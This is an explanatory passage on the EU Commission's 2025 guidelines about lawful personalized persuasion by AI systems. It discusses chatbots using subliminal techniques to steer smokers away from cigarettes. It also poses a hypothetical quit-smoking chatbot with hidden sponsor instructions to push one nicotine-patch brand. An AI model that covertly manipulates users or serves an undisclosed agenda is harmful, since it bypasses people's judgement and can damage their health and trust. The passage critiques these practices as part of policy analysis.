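The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not legally binding, allow some personalized persuasion. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, persuasion is lawful when a system makes personalized recommendations with transparent algorithms and respects the user's preferences and controls. Another law firm, Arthur Cox, adds that personalized advertising is not manipulative in itself, provided it also complies with data protection, consumer and online platform law.

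Both firms report that the guidelines go further on smoking, allowing a chatbot to use even subliminal techniques to steer people away from cigarettes because this is unlikely to cause significant harm. This argument is weaker than the one from transparency, because it covers only the outcome and leaves out the harm of bypassing someone's judgement. Secrecy is also unlikely to help. A smoker who has openly asked to be persuaded doesn't need it, and users in the eight-week experiment became less willing to keep a chatbot that seemed to be trying to influence them.

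An adviser that shares the user's goal can also have a hidden one. Suppose the smoker's chatbot helps him quit, as he agreed, but also has instructions he doesn't know about to recommend one brand of nicotine patch. If the patches work as well for him as the alternatives, he spends a few extra pounds at most. If gum or a prescription drug would suit him better, he may start smoking again and conclude that he can't quit. Under the conditions for lawful persuasion, the chatbot would have to tell him about the sponsor and let him turn the recommendations off. The bookshop results suggest that telling him might not change which patch he buys, so it is safer to leave the brand out of the model's instructions.
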